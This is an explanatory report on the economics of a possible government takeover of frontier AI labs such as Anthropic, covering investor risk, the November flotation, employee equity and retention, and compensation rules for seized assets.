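The effect of proposals for government stakes on prices is no easier to isolate. Sanders put forward his plan on the same day that Anthropic confidentially filed to go public and Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centers, so any price move then would have reflected all three. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Ban Forces AI Investors to Reckon With Political Risk* (2026) described the controls later that month as a wake-up call for owners of AI stocks, many of whom had been watching high valuations and heavy spending instead of political risk.

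### What Anthropic told investors

A company that sells shares to the public in the United States must describe the main risks to buyers. Anthropic published its description on October 26. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts almost 70,000 words of risk factors, compared with fewer than 16,000 in Meta's equivalent filing.

Anthropic warned investors that its views on AI policy and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, reports that the company still expects to keep speaking out. Anthropic said officials might investigate it, apply rules to it but not to its rivals, or treat it worse in contracts and staff visas. It also listed the court case over the supply-chain label, the possible return of export controls,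 a Federal Trade Commission inquiry and possible antitrust scrutiny of its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom.

Customers as well as investors may react to political risk. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic said the Pentagon dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Nolan includes possible nationalization among the filing's political risks.

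Investors learned little from this about how likely a takeover was. Companies list remote dangers alongside likely ones because an investor who loses money can sue over an omission. Anthropic did not estimate h or give a formula for c.

The company's commitments to buy computing power increase the amount shareholders could lose from political risks. Mills puts the commitments at $750 billion, slightly below Mowshowitz's estimate, and notes that some require minimum payments even if demand is weak. Suppose a lab has revenue of $100 billion and costs of $80 billion, all fixed. A government order restricting exports that cut revenue by 10% would halve its profit. A share price could therefore fall steeply on news of government intervention even if nobody expected the state to take ownership.

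### Seizing control without buying the company

Porcaro argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* (2026) that Anthropic's share structure might let the government take control for much less than the company is worth. He starts with an ordinary company that has 100 million shares at $2 each. The government could pay $200 million for all of them, or $102 million for 51%, which would be enough to choose the board.

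Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two kinds of stock that carry votes but no claim on profits. Class T stock lets a trust with no financial interest in the company elect most of the directors. A single Class F share gives the founders' company 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

A government that seized both would control the company while leaving almost all its economic value with other shareholders. Porcaro thinks compensation would be more than zero, because control is worth something, but might be far below the $1.4 trillion valuation Anthropic was then seeking. The other shareholders might also have a weak claim. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can put its public purpose ahead of profit, and it had warned investors that the trust might act against their financial interests.

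Courts might not accept this. They usually value property at what a willing buyer would pay, and a buyer might pay a great deal to control a company of this size. Porcaro expects shareholders to sue and acknowledges that judges could be skeptical of such a novel seizure. A president acting alone would face another objection, because the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills in 1952 without Congress's approval. Porcaro also says that engineers might leave, and he doubts that any of this will happen soon.

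The argument still matters for the share price, because cheap control could raise h. Suppose a government would pay $200 billion to control a lab but not $1.5 trillion. It would not take over the lab if it had to buy every share, but it might if it could take only the control shares.

The other shareholders would then receive no payment, and for them c would be whatever their shares were worth under state control. If officials ran the lab much as before, c could be close to 100%. If they reserved its best models for the military, c could be very low. Porcaro thinks shareholders would have a better case in court if the government shut the business than if it kept the business running, so they might get no compensation for a partial loss.

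Other companies have similar structures. A nonprofit with a 26% stake in OpenAI appoints OpenAI's entire board, and Mark Zuckerberg controls 61% of the votes at Meta with about 13% of the stock.

### The prospect of a rescue

State involvement can also raise share prices, if investors expect the government to save a failing lab and pay its owners. In the $10 trillion example, the threshold lowered the firm's value from $1.4 trillion to $1.0 trillion. If the state also paid the owners $0.8 trillion whenever the firm failed, the value would return to $1.4 trillion, the same as if investors expected no state involvement.

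Banks provide some evidence that investors pay more for shares in firms they expect the government to rescue. In 1984 an American regulator indicated that the government would not let the largest banks fail. O'Hara and Shaw (1990), in *Deposit Insurance and Wealth Effects*, found that shares in those banks rose relative to the market, while shares in banks not included fell.

AI investors may have less reason to expect the same treatment. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, Schneier and Sanders (2026; the data scientist, not the senator) call the two companies "too valuable to let die". They want the government to turn failed labs into public agencies but oppose a payout for executives or investors. A rescue on those terms would keep the models running without supporting the share price, just as the nationalization of Northern Rock left its shareholders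 with nothing.

Lenders and suppliers could still gain from a takeover. If the state took on a failed lab's contracts, the companies that lease it computing power would get paid. If they expect this, they might offer a risky lab better terms today, which would indirectly help its shareholders. Nobody has measured how much of any AI firm's value depends on this expectation.

### The November flotation

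When Anthropic went public, investors already knew about the Pentagon dispute, the export controls and the Sanders bill. Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress. According to *Anthropic's IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (Blakeley, 2026), the company first sought $70 to $78 a share, which implied a value of up to $1.4 trillion. A scandal at Nvidia, which makes AI chips, had unsettled the sector the week before.

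Demand was strong enough for Anthropic to charge more. Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each on November 19, raising $81.3 billion. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price.

Investors would not have paid these prices if they had thought an uncompensated takeover was nearly certain within a year or two. The prices are easier to reconcile with a moderate risk. In the formula, a share that pays $1 is worth $25 if growth is 6% and there is no takeover risk, or if growth is 7% and there is a 2% yearly risk with half the value recovered. Nobody can forecast Anthropic's growth to within a percentage point, so the price alone can't distinguish these two cases. In Morningstar's interview, Rolfes estimated the company's profit margin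 at 44% and said it had to reach 70% to justify the expected price. That increase would raise profit by 59% on the same revenue, much more than the takeover discount in most of the examples above.

Spending on data centers has not fallen either. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta all planned to invest far more in 2026 than in 2025, with most of the increase going to AI, so the year's interventions do not seem to have scared investors out of the industry. But these four companies have other profitable businesses and can use or rent out a data center even if an AI lab loses its independence. They might also have spent more without the threat of takeover, or be spending faster because of it.

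Investors would need a second lab with similar prospects but a lower risk of takeover to separate that risk from everything else that affects a lab's share price. They had no such lab to compare with Anthropic when it listed its shares, because it was the first standalone AI lab to do so in the United States. Large technology companies are poor comparisons because AI is only part of their business.

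The price of a contract that paid out only after a takeover would be a closer measure of the probability of one, though it would also include whatever extra traders would pay for protection. Traders would first have to agree on what counted as a takeover. After the June order, such a contract would have paid nothing if the definition depended on who owns the shares, but it might have paid in full if the definition depended on who decides how a model can be used.

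## Employee equity, hiring and retention

AI firms pay their engineers and researchers largely in shares, so a takeover threatens staff pay as well as the owners' investment. The shares usually vest over several years, often four, so an employee earns part of them each year and loses the rest by leaving.

### How the threat lowers the value of a share grant

Employees own their vested shares, so in a takeover they would receive the same compensation as any other shareholder. They can also sell those shares before a takeover if there are buyers. Unvested shares offer neither protection because they are a promise from the employer, which a state that took over the company could cancel or replace with an ordinary government salary.

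Suppose an engineer receives a $4 million grant that vests by $1 million at the end of each year, and sells each part as it vests. Each year there is a 10% risk of takeover, in which case the engineer gets 25% of whatever has not yet vested.

| Part vesting after | Chance that no takeover has happened | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 90% | $925,000 |
| 2 years | 81% | $858,000 |
| 3 years | 73% | $797,000 |
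| 4 years | 66% | $742,000 |

The whole grant is worth about $3.3 million, or 17% less than its face value. The lab would have to grant $4.8 million in shares to make up the difference. An engineer with most of her savings in one company might want even more, because she cannot spread the risk as an investor can.

The threat of takeover also makes it cheaper for a rival to hire her. She would give up about $2.6 million in expectation by leaving after the first year, instead of the $3 million she would give up if there were no risk of takeover.

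Staff who see this will ask for cash, faster vesting or more chances to sell their shares. If the lab let 40% of the grant vest in the first year, then 30%, 20% and 10% in the next three, the expected loss would fall from 17% to 14%. But only $400,000 would be left to vest in the final year, so the engineer would have less reason to stay. Paying in cash avoids the problem but uses money the lab could spend on computing power.

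The Sanders bill's rule on new shares would also push labs to pay staff in cash rather than stock. Because the Treasury would receive matching shares, private owners would bear the full cost of $1 million paid in stock, but only half the cost of $1 million paid in cash.

Whether staff leave also depends on which companies they expect the state to take over. If they think only their own lab is at risk, as Anthropic's staff might have during its dispute with the Pentagon, they can move to a rival whose shares are safer. If they expect the state to take over the whole industry, they would have to move to another country or another kind of work to avoid it.

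### Pay and turnover in 2026

Staff at the leading labs have already sold a lot of stock. Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*, put the total for OpenAI and Anthropic at $14 billion in June. Since staff have other reasons to sell, this is not evidence that they feared a takeover.

Unvested shares have not stopped senior people from leaving OpenAI. According to 智东西's *OpenAI乱套了，11员大将集体跑路* (2026), at least 11 executives and project leaders left between April and July, including the head of safety systems. Three people who had run Stargate, its data center project, went to Meta. Denise Dresser, another senior executive, left in August after about eight months. 乐天's *OpenAI人才流失潮在IPO前夕敲响“重大警钟”* (2026) quotes an AI startup founder who thought Dresser had probably given up a large pay package.

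These departures have other explanations. Two of the executives who left in 2026 were ill, and OpenAI had cut back projects such as video generation and hardware. With so many people leaving for ordinary reasons, it would be hard to tell from departures alone whether staff had begun to fear a takeover.

### Why a state cannot seize the staff

A lab's researchers can still resign after a state takes its shares, buildings and chips. *A Theory of Debt Based on the Inalienability of Human Capital* (Hart and Moore, 1994) studies a similar problem between an entrepreneur and an investor. The entrepreneur cannot bind himself to keep working on the project, and the possibility that he will quit limits how much he can credibly promise to repay.

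Suppose a project will bring in $100 million if its founder stays and $40 million if someone else runs it. A founder who owes the investor $70 million can threaten to leave unless the investor settles for slightly more than $40 million. An investor who foresees this will not lend on the promise of $70 million. This is the reverse of the hold-up in the earlier examples, because the people with the skills impose worse terms on whoever owns the assets.

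The same threat to leave could deter a takeover. Suppose a lab is worth $1 trillion to the state with its staff and $500 billion without them, and the state would have to pay the owners $600 billion. The state gains $400 billion if the staff stay and loses $100 billion if they leave, so a takeover is not worthwhile if the state thinks a mass departure is more than 80% likely. If the state pays the owners nothing, it gains at least $500 billion whether or not the staff leave. The threat therefore protects owners best when the law already requires the state to pay them.

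The state could also pay the staff to stay. In the example, it could give 5,000 people $20 million each, a total of $100 billion, and still gain $300 billion after compensating the owners. On this reasoning, scarce skills protect the pay of the people who have them more than they protect shareholders. But the bank rescues suggest that voters might not allow such large payments.

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within days. This showed how much bargaining power staff could have, but Microsoft had offered them jobs, and such an offer might not be possible if the state had taken over the whole industry. Loyalty may not have been the employees' only motive, because the crisis had also put at risk a share sale they were waiting for.

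In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former employee of a leading lab, argues that state pressure could destroy what the state wanted to control, because much of what researchers know is not written down and nobody can force them to work as hard as before. Three or four important people leaving within a month could disrupt research across the company. This scenario is a thought experiment, though Meta's experience gives it some support. Meta hired researchers from other labs with pay packages worth tens of millions of dollars but had not caught up with the leaders by early 2026, when jhallard was writing.

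A government that feared employees would leave might make it harder for them to do so. jhallard points out that many lab employees depend on visas, which officials could renew quickly for one company's staff and slowly for another's. Officials could also require security clearances for some research and exempt favored labs. The June export order had already barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using its best models. Such measures could backfire because foreign researchers might leave the country and others might refuse to join a lab they could not easily leave.

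### Why staff might stay

Some researchers would stay because they are patriotic or because a state-run lab had the most computing power. According to jhallard, many of the most important researchers are already rich and care more about the purpose of the work than about another million dollars. Their reaction would therefore depend on what the state asked them to do. Researchers who joined a lab to make AI safe might stay if the state slowed development and leave if it ordered them to remove safeguards.

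At Anthropic, staff would lose influence as well as money. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. They would presumably lose that power if the state took control of the company.

Security clearances can also discourage people from leaving. A researcher who has worked on classified systems cannot describe that work to a new employer, which makes her less valuable elsewhere. Unlike a retention bonus, this secrecy costs the state little money, but it also stops colleagues from sharing ideas and could slow the research.

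Staff will have less bargaining power as AI systems do more of the research. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's core business plan as "closing the loop", where AI improves AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. jhallard contrasts a lab that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers with one where 15 executives oversee mostly automated research. The state could control the second lab much more easily because it has long experience of managing executives.

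If a capability threshold triggers the takeover, the threat of resignations might be weakest just when the state most wants to act. A lab would probably reach such a threshold at about the time its systems could replace many of its researchers.

### Pay limits after the American bailouts

The US government limited pay at companies it rescued in 2008 and 2009 under the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). The strictest rules applied to the seven that received exceptional help: the insurer AIG, Bank of America, Citigroup, General Motors, Chrysler, and the car lenders Chrysler Financial and Ally. Kenneth Feinberg, a lawyer the Treasury appointed as "special master", set the pay of the 25 highest-paid employees at each.

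Feinberg generally limited cash salaries to $500,000 and had much of the rest paid in shares that employees could cash in only over several years. Total pay for these employees fell by an average of 54.8% between 2008 and 2009, according to the Congressional Oversight Panel's *Executive Compensation Restrictions in the Troubled Asset Relief Program* (2011). The Treasury said average cash pay fell by more than 90%, Banker & Tradesman reported.

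Of the people whose pay Feinberg set in October 2009, 84% were still at their companies the following March, according to *Final Report of Special Master Kenneth R. Feinberg* (2010). The report advises skepticism toward companies that predict mass departures. But SIGTARP, the program's inspector general, points out in *The Special Master's Determinations for Executive Compensation of Companies Receiving Exceptional Assistance* (2012) that the figure covers only five of the seven companies and leaves out everyone who quit before the October rulings.

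Counting those people changes the result considerably. The Congressional Oversight Panel reports that 40 of the 175 top employees left between January and October 2009, while Congress and the Treasury were writing the rules, and another 17 left before the next pay review. In total, about a third left in roughly a year. Some probably left because their company had failed, not because of pay.

The low number of departures after October 2009 does not show that a strict pay cap would be harmless, because the limits were less strict than they sound. SIGTARP found that companies won concessions by warning that important people would leave, and that Feinberg's office approved pay packages of $5 million or more for 49 people between 2009 and 2011.

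Employees can also stay but stop trying. AIG's chief executive, Robert Benmosche, told SIGTARP, "You don't always lose people, but you lose their hearts and minds." He was arguing for higher pay, but his point matters for AI research because a lab may gain little from someone who comes to work without any new ideas. The pay rules also hurt hiring. A General Motors executive said that some candidates for finance chief refused to be interviewed because of them.

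A study of 263 banks approved for government rescue money found that 35 turned it down, and that banks with higher-paid chief executives were more likely to refuse. Boston College reports that the banks that took the money lost more executives but performed no worse. The pay limits that came with the money may not have caused the extra departures, because weaker banks may have been more likely both to take the money and to replace their managers.

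### AIG's retention bonuses

AIG's financial products unit, whose losses led to the rescue, had promised its staff retention awards before the pay law of February 2009. About 400 employees received nearly $56 million in December 2008 and about $168 million in March 2009. Protesters went to employees' homes, and members of Congress introduced bills to tax the awards. AIG asked everyone who had received more than $100,000 to return half, and staff eventually repaid or gave up more than $45 million.

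The 2009 law banned most new bonuses and retention awards for top employees at rescued companies, but it exempted existing binding contracts. AIG refused to renegotiate its contracts and paid later awards as planned. A retention promise made before a takeover can therefore remain legally binding, although employees may face strong pressure to return the money.

AIG also resisted paying its staff in shares, which it considered almost worthless. Because Chrysler Financial was closing down, Feinberg let the company pay mostly in cash rather than shares. Of the 22 top employees whose pay he set at Chrysler Financial, 17 stayed into 2010. Cash may also suit researchers whom a state needs only until it has learned to run their systems.

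### Longer-lasting limits, and how far they apply to researchers

Pay limits can last much longer than a financial crisis. The US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008, and in 2015 Congress capped their chief executives' pay at $600,000. Each company later gave some of its chief executive's duties to a president who earned more than $3 million a year. In 2019 their regulator's inspector general concluded that this got around the cap.

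The British state owned most of the Royal Bank of Scotland after 2008. The bank's chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a share bonus of almost £1 million in 2012 after a political outcry. In 2014 the body that managed the state's shares refused to let the bank pay bonuses worth twice an employee's salary, which other banks could do if their shareholders agreed. The bank was shrinking its investment banking business in those years, so it would have lost many of its bankers whatever it paid them.

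These cases concern executives and bankers at failed companies during a deep recession, when few other firms were hiring. Their shares had collapsed, and the public blamed them for the crisis. A leading AI researcher in 2026 has valuable shares and several rival companies bidding for her, and California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. If the state took over one successful lab and capped pay, it should expect more departures than the rescued companies had. Those companies would be a closer comparison if the state took over every American lab, because researchers would have fewer places to go.

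The political reaction may carry over to AI labs better than the departure rates do. Voters who objected to $168 million for 400 people would probably object to tens of millions for one researcher. That opposition may prevent a state from paying market rates to keep a lab's researchers.

### Pay terms for a takeover

A lab can write protection against a takeover into its employment contracts.

| Term | What it rewards | Main cost |
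|---|---|---|
| All shares vest when control changes | Staying until the takeover | Staff can leave the next day |
| Shares vest if the employee is also dismissed | Staying afterwards | People who resign on principle lose their shares |
| A third party holds cash for staff who stay a set time | Staying until the payment date | Money sits idle, and staff may do little work |
| Bonuses for safety or handover work | Finishing the listed tasks | Staff may neglect tasks that are not listed |

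Suppose the state takes over the lab two years into the engineer's grant, when $2 million has not vested. If all her shares vest at once, she doesn't lose the unvested ones, but she is compensated like any other shareholder and may get less than they were worth. At a 60% recovery rate, she gets $1.2 million for those shares. With this protection, her original grant would have been worth about $3.6 million instead of $3.3 million.

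If a takeover makes equity vest immediately, employees lose their financial reason to stay. If a capability threshold triggers the takeover and compensation is generous, staff with large unvested grants would gain from reaching the threshold sooner, and might skip safety checks to do so.

Requiring dismissal as well avoids both problems, since an engineer who keeps her job gets nothing early. But her old shares may no longer exist after the takeover, so the contract has to provide for cash or new shares that vest on the same dates. It should probably also treat some resignations as dismissals. Otherwise a safety researcher who resigned rather than remove safeguards would forfeit whatever had not vested, while a colleague dismissed by the state would receive the full amount. However, each additional reason for resigning that qualifies weakens the incentive to stay.

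These terms also need to define control, and a definition based on share ownership would not have covered the June export order. A new law could block some payments too, as the 2009 law did when it barred rescued companies from making exit payments to their ten most senior employees.

A cash fund held by an independent trustee doesn't depend on the share price or the new owner's goodwill. Setting aside $2 million for each of 1,000 important employees would take $2 billion. If the fund earned 4% and the lab could have earned 10% by investing the money itself, the lab would give up $120 million a year in returns, a small amount for a lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars. A trustee can stop the state from withholding the money, but not from taxing it, as members of Congress tried to do with AIG's awards.

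A lab can check whether staff stayed more easily than whether they worked well, which is the argument for paying part of the fund for particular tasks. The lab could reward staff for recording how it tests its models, training successors and passing on unresolved safety problems. It should not pay a bonus for a year without accidents, because staff could earn that by hiding near misses. Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict that staff paid to produce documents may write many pages but leave out the judgment that made the tests useful.

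Handover work also makes researchers easier to replace. Staff who rely on being indispensable to deter a takeover, or to bargain with the state after one, have a reason to write down as little as possible. The bonus would have to make up for the bargaining power they would lose. Owners might not want to pay it before a takeover, because good records would make their lab more useful to a state that seized it.

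## Whether full compensation leads to too much investment

Owners who are certain of full payment lose nothing in a takeover, so they invest as if no takeover were possible. That would fix the underinvestment described earlier, but it can also lead owners to pay for things that a takeover will make useless. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that if owners cannot affect the state's decision to take their land, it is efficient to pay them nothing and inefficient to pay them full value.

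*Uncompensated Takings* (Lee 2019) illustrates the argument with a landowner who can spend $4,000 on an improvement that will bring her $5,000 if she keeps the land. There is a 50% chance that the government will take the land for an airport, where the improvement would be useless. The improvement is therefore worth $2,500 on average, so building it wastes $1,500. She won't build it if she expects no compensation, but if the government would pay her the full $5,000, she will build it and gain $1,000 either way. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that people take more risk when someone else bears the loss.

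### How much of the investment survives

In the earlier numerical example, a firm that invests K billion dollars earns 20√K billion and faces a 30% chance of takeover. Suppose a takeover destroys the project, so the surviving value (s) is zero. Society then gets the revenue only 70% of the time, and the best investment for society is $49 billion, which brings in $98 billion on average, a net gain of $49 billion. Owners who expect full compensation invest $100 billion, which brings society $140 billion on average, a net gain of $40 billion. Full compensation therefore costs society $9 billion.

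Refunding what the owners spent also leads them to invest 100, as in the earlier example of a rescue.

If the whole project survives a takeover, the right investment is 100, and society loses 9 if the state pays no compensation. Paying a fixed sum leaves investment at 49 in both cases, which is right if nothing survives but too low if everything does.

| Surviving value (s) | Best investment | Loss to society if owners recover nothing | If they recover half | If they recover everything |
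|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 49 | 0 | 2.25 | 9 |
| 50% | 72 | 2.25 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 100% | 100 | 9 | 2.25 | 0 |

The loss here is 9 × (c − s)², where c is the share of the revenue that owners recover and s is the share that society keeps. The loss is zero when the two shares are equal, so owners should recover the same share as society keeps. Hermalin (1995), in *An Economic Analysis of Takings*, reaches the related conclusion that efficient compensation depends on what society gains from the taking. If nobody knows s in advance, paying owners half the revenue is the cautious choice in this example, because the loss can't exceed 2.25.

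### Which AI assets would keep their value

A state might take over an AI lab because it wants what the lab has built, whereas a state that takes a house to make room for an airport has no use for the house. A state might also take over a lab to stop its work. No state has yet taken over a leading lab, so the entries below are guesses.

| Asset | Value left if the state wants to use the lab's AI | Value left if the state wants to stop it |
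|---|---|---|
| Data centers | Most | Much, if others can rent them |
| Model weights | Most, until better models appear | Little or none |
| Safety research | Most, if the researchers stay | Much, if other labs can use it |
| Consumer products | Little, if the military gets priority | Little or none |

Full compensation is therefore easiest to defend for data centers. For model weights, the case for it depends on why the state steps in. If owners expected full payment for any model that officials shut down, they would have little reason to avoid training one that was likely to be shut down.

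A single payment based on the share price would fit this pattern badly, because it would compensate firms much more fully for consumer products than for safety research. The state could pay a different rate for each kind of asset, but labs would then have a reason to label ordinary research as safety research.

American law already roughly matches compensation to the value that survives. Lee, in *Emergency Takings*, explains that the government must pay for property it confiscates in an emergency, but that courts have repeatedly excused it from paying for property it destroys. This gives the state a reason to destroy too much. If a model's weights were worth $50 billion to the state and $100 billion to their owners, the state would have to pay $100 billion to keep them but nothing to delete them. Lee finds the main justifications for the exception unpersuasive and argues that owners of destroyed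 property should receive partial compensation when the emergency severely limits what the government can pay.

### How much owners would really overinvest

Lee doubts that landowners often overinvest because of compensation. The $4,000 improvement is worth building if the chance of a taking is below 20%, and few owners could tell a 15% chance from a 25% one. Those who saw a serious risk would usually build somewhere else, because the government generally does not pay for profits lost while rebuilding.

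AI labs cannot estimate the risk of a takeover precisely either, but they know more about it than most landowners know about the risk of losing their land. A lab can see how close its next model is to a capability threshold, and it employs people to follow what officials are planning. If the state will take over whichever lab crosses the threshold, a lab cannot avoid the risk by building elsewhere. A few labs account for much of the industry's spending, so a mistake by one of them could waste far more than a landowner's mistake.

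Lee's point about lost time does apply to AI. Founders who want to build the next model would lose that chance in a takeover, even if the state paid the full market price for their shares. So they would have some reason to avoid a takeover under almost any compensation rule.

### Governments that pay nothing take too much

The best-known reply to Blume and colleagues is that governments need to bear the cost of what they take. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion to its owners but only $300 billion in state hands. If the state pays nothing, officials see a gain of $300 billion, although society loses $200 billion. Having to pay the full $500 billion would stop them from taking the lab. Blume and colleagues call this mistake "fiscal illusion" and accept that it may justify more compensation.

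Miceli and Segerson (2007), in *Private Property, Public Use, and Just Compensation*, describe a 1989 model by William Fischel and Perry Shapiro in which a majority whose own land is safe decides how much of other people's land to take. Full payment restrains the majority but leads owners to overinvest, so the best rule is to pay only part of the market value. A fixed sum can prevent both excessive taking and overinvestment if it equals what the property would be worth had its owner invested the right amount. In the example where nothing survives, that sum is 140, the revenue from an investment of 49, regardless of what the firm actually spent. To set the sum for an AI lab, a valuer would have to know how much the lab should have invested, which is much harder to judge than the right size of house for a plot of land.

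Compensation may not restrain officials who care more about politics than budgets. Lee cites evidence that governments respond more to political incentives than to fiscal ones. *Pluralism and Regulatory Failure* (Boyd and Brennan, 1995) concludes that the state should compensate owners for land regulation only if owners and environmentalists have unequal political influence. The AI industry as a whole has plenty of influence, but one lab can fall out of favor, as Anthropic did with the Pentagon. Compensation would probably matter most to a lab in that position.

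Hermalin proposes two ways to ensure that property goes to whoever values it more. The state could pay the owner what the property is worth in public use, or it could take the property without payment but let the owner buy it back at that value. Suppose a lab is worth $500 billion to its owners and $800 billion to the state. Under the first rule, the owners receive $800 billion. Under the second, they lose the lab without payment, since they would not spend $800 billion to buy back something worth $500 billion to them.

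Both methods depend on knowing what the lab is worth to the state. Only officials could estimate that for a military model, and they would prefer a low figure when paying and a high one when selling. The buy-back rule would also let them raise money by threatening takeovers they did not want. If the state counted the removal of a danger as part of its gain, paying the owners the full gain would reward them for building something more dangerous.

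Miceli and Segerson (1994), in *Regulatory Takings*, suggest that the state should pay full value for an intervention that does more harm than good, and nothing for one that is worthwhile. The cost would deter officials from unjustified interventions. Owners would then expect only justified ones, for which they would receive nothing, so they would not overinvest. Miceli and Segerson think this rule explains two Supreme Court cases about Pennsylvania laws that made companies leave coal in the ground to prevent cave-ins. The court required compensation in 1922 but not in 1987, by which time coal mattered less and the homes above it were worth more.

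A court reviewing an AI takeover might lack the evidence to apply this rule. Aisbett, Karp and McAusland (2008), in *Police-powers, regulatory takings and the efficient compensation of domestic and foreign investors*, model a court that knows less than the regulator about the harm a project would cause. They find that the rule can still work if the government pays more than the owners' loss whenever it loses the case. If the court would decide for the owners half the time in a borderline case, the payment has to be twice their lost profits. The owners of a lab that lost $500 billion in profits would then be owed $1 trillion, which a legislature would be unlikely to accept. A court that deferred to officials on national security would rarely order any payment.

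### Insurance and average values

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argues that the market should handle the risk of a change in government policy because it is much like other business risks. In the example, an insurer could promise to pay the firm's full revenue after a takeover, for a premium of 30% of that revenue. Raising investment from 49 to 100 would add 60 to guaranteed revenue but 18 to the premium and 51 to the cost, so the firm would stay at 49. That is the best level for society if a takeover destroys the project, but if the project survives, the premium discourages investment that society would want.

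An industry with a few very large firms is hard to insure. Lee points out that private insurers have fewer customers to spread a loss across than the state has taxpayers, and that they can run out of money. Taking over all the leading labs at once would produce claims of trillions of dollars. *Government Relief for Risk Associated with Government Action* (Kaplow 1989) also assumes that the probability of government action is fixed, but a lab can change it by crossing a threshold. Kaplow does note that shareholders with varied investments need little insurance.

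Nosal (2001), in *The taking of land*, designed a rule under which self-interested officials take the right amount of property even though owners receive full market value. Each owner receives the average value of all properties, funded by taxes on the owners. One owner's spending barely changes the average when there are thousands of similar plots, but it has a larger effect when there are only five labs. If ordinary taxpayers funded the payments, each lab in the example would invest about 58 instead of 49.

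The bigger problem is that AI labs differ so much in value. Suppose three labs are worth $1.5 trillion, $250 billion and $50 billion, and the state pays their average value, $600 billion, for any lab it takes. The largest lab's owners would recover 40% of its value, and the smallest lab's owners would receive twelve times what they lost. Officials who cared only about the budget would have reason to take the largest lab, and owners of small labs would hope for a takeover.

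Taxes can also correct the incentive to overinvest. *Public Goods, Taxes, and Takings* (Miceli, 2007) finds that the compensation rule does not affect investment if the landowners it protects also pay the taxes that fund the compensation. In the example, a levy of 30% of revenue would work like the insurer's premium. If general taxpayers paid instead, the labs would be protected without paying for it.

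### Investment that creates the danger

Sometimes the state steps in because of what the investment has produced. In an earlier example, every $1.5 billion of investment added one percentage point to the risk of takeover. Suppose that, in this example, the state acts only when a project proves dangerous, and always shuts it down before it does any harm. With no compensation, the firm invests $25 billion, which is best for society, and the average net gain is $58 billion. With full compensation, it invests $100 billion, the chance of a shutdown rises to 67%, and society loses $33 billion on average.

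Even a fixed payment encourages too much investment here, because the owners are more likely to collect it if they invest more. A promise of $100 billion would raise the firm's investment from 25 to about 40. If the state sometimes acted too late to prevent harm, even 25 would be too much. Aisbett and colleagues say a tax on capital is appropriate when the harm grows with the amount invested.

They also find that compensation attracts too many firms to a risky industry. Suppose a new lab's project would lose $20 billion on average. A 30% chance of receiving $140 billion from the state is worth $42 billion, so investors would fund the lab anyway.

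*Large investors, regulatory taking and investor-state dispute settlement* (Konrad, 2017) finds that large firms may overinvest to secure permissive regulation, and that even an ideal system of compensation for foreign investors can make this worse. The model concerns international investment, but a few AI labs could behave the same way. A government might hesitate to close a lab that had become a large part of the economy, and would hesitate more if it also had to pay the owners.

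American courts have long allowed states to stop some harmful activities without compensating the owners. In 1887 the Supreme Court upheld a Kansas ban on breweries on this ground. In 1992 it said that a state need not compensate an owner for banning something that the state's ordinary law of nuisance already prohibited. Fischel has suggested paying owners only when the state demands more of them than normal behavior. Normal behavior is hard to define for leading AI labs, because there are few of them and each new model can do things that earlier ones could not.

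Paying no compensation also has a drawback, because owners may hurry to finish before the state acts. Miceli and Segerson mention landowners who cut down their trees before anyone can find an endangered species there. Suppose a lab can earn $80 billion by releasing a model now or $100 billion by waiting a year, but there is a 30% chance that a new law will block the release during that year. Without compensation, waiting is worth only $70 billion on average, so the lab releases the model now. It would wait if the state promised to pay more than about $33 billion for a blocked model. Compensation would be useful if the extra year made the model safer, even though it also encourages labs to build models that the state may have to block.

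### Choosing the valuation date

The valuation date affects how much of the owners' investment the state pays for. If the valuer uses the day of the takeover, the payment includes recent investment, but both sides can influence the figure. Officials could lower it by issuing an order restricting the company's exports shortly before the takeover. A lab that expected to trigger a takeover by crossing a threshold could wait to cross it until its share price was high. The date is important to Jingye's claim in the British Steel case because the state controlled the company for fifteen months before taking it over.

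Share prices become a poor guide to a firm's value as a takeover becomes more likely, because they already reflect the expected compensation. Suppose the law promises 90% of the share price on the last day before a takeover, and a share would be worth $100 without the threat. At a 50% chance of takeover, the price settles at about $91. At 99%, it settles at about $9, because investors expect to receive 90% of a price that the threat has already lowered. If the law promised 100% of the price and investors were certain of the takeover, any price would be consistent with the rule.

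Using an earlier valuation date avoids this but turns the payment into a fixed sum. Britain's 1977 law nationalizing aircraft makers and shipbuilders valued the companies' shares over the six months ending February 28, 1974, the day of the election that brought Labour to power. Talk of nationalization after the election could not lower the payment. But the owners got nothing for later growth and no adjustment for inflation, although consumer prices rose by more than 70% before the state took the companies. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the terms in 1986 after former owners challenged them.

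If an AI law based compensation on each lab's value on the day the government proposed the law, the labs would expect no compensation for later investment. In the example, they would invest 49, which is too little if the state would keep using what they built. If the law instead set a future valuation date, labs would have reason to rush spending before that date and cut it afterwards.

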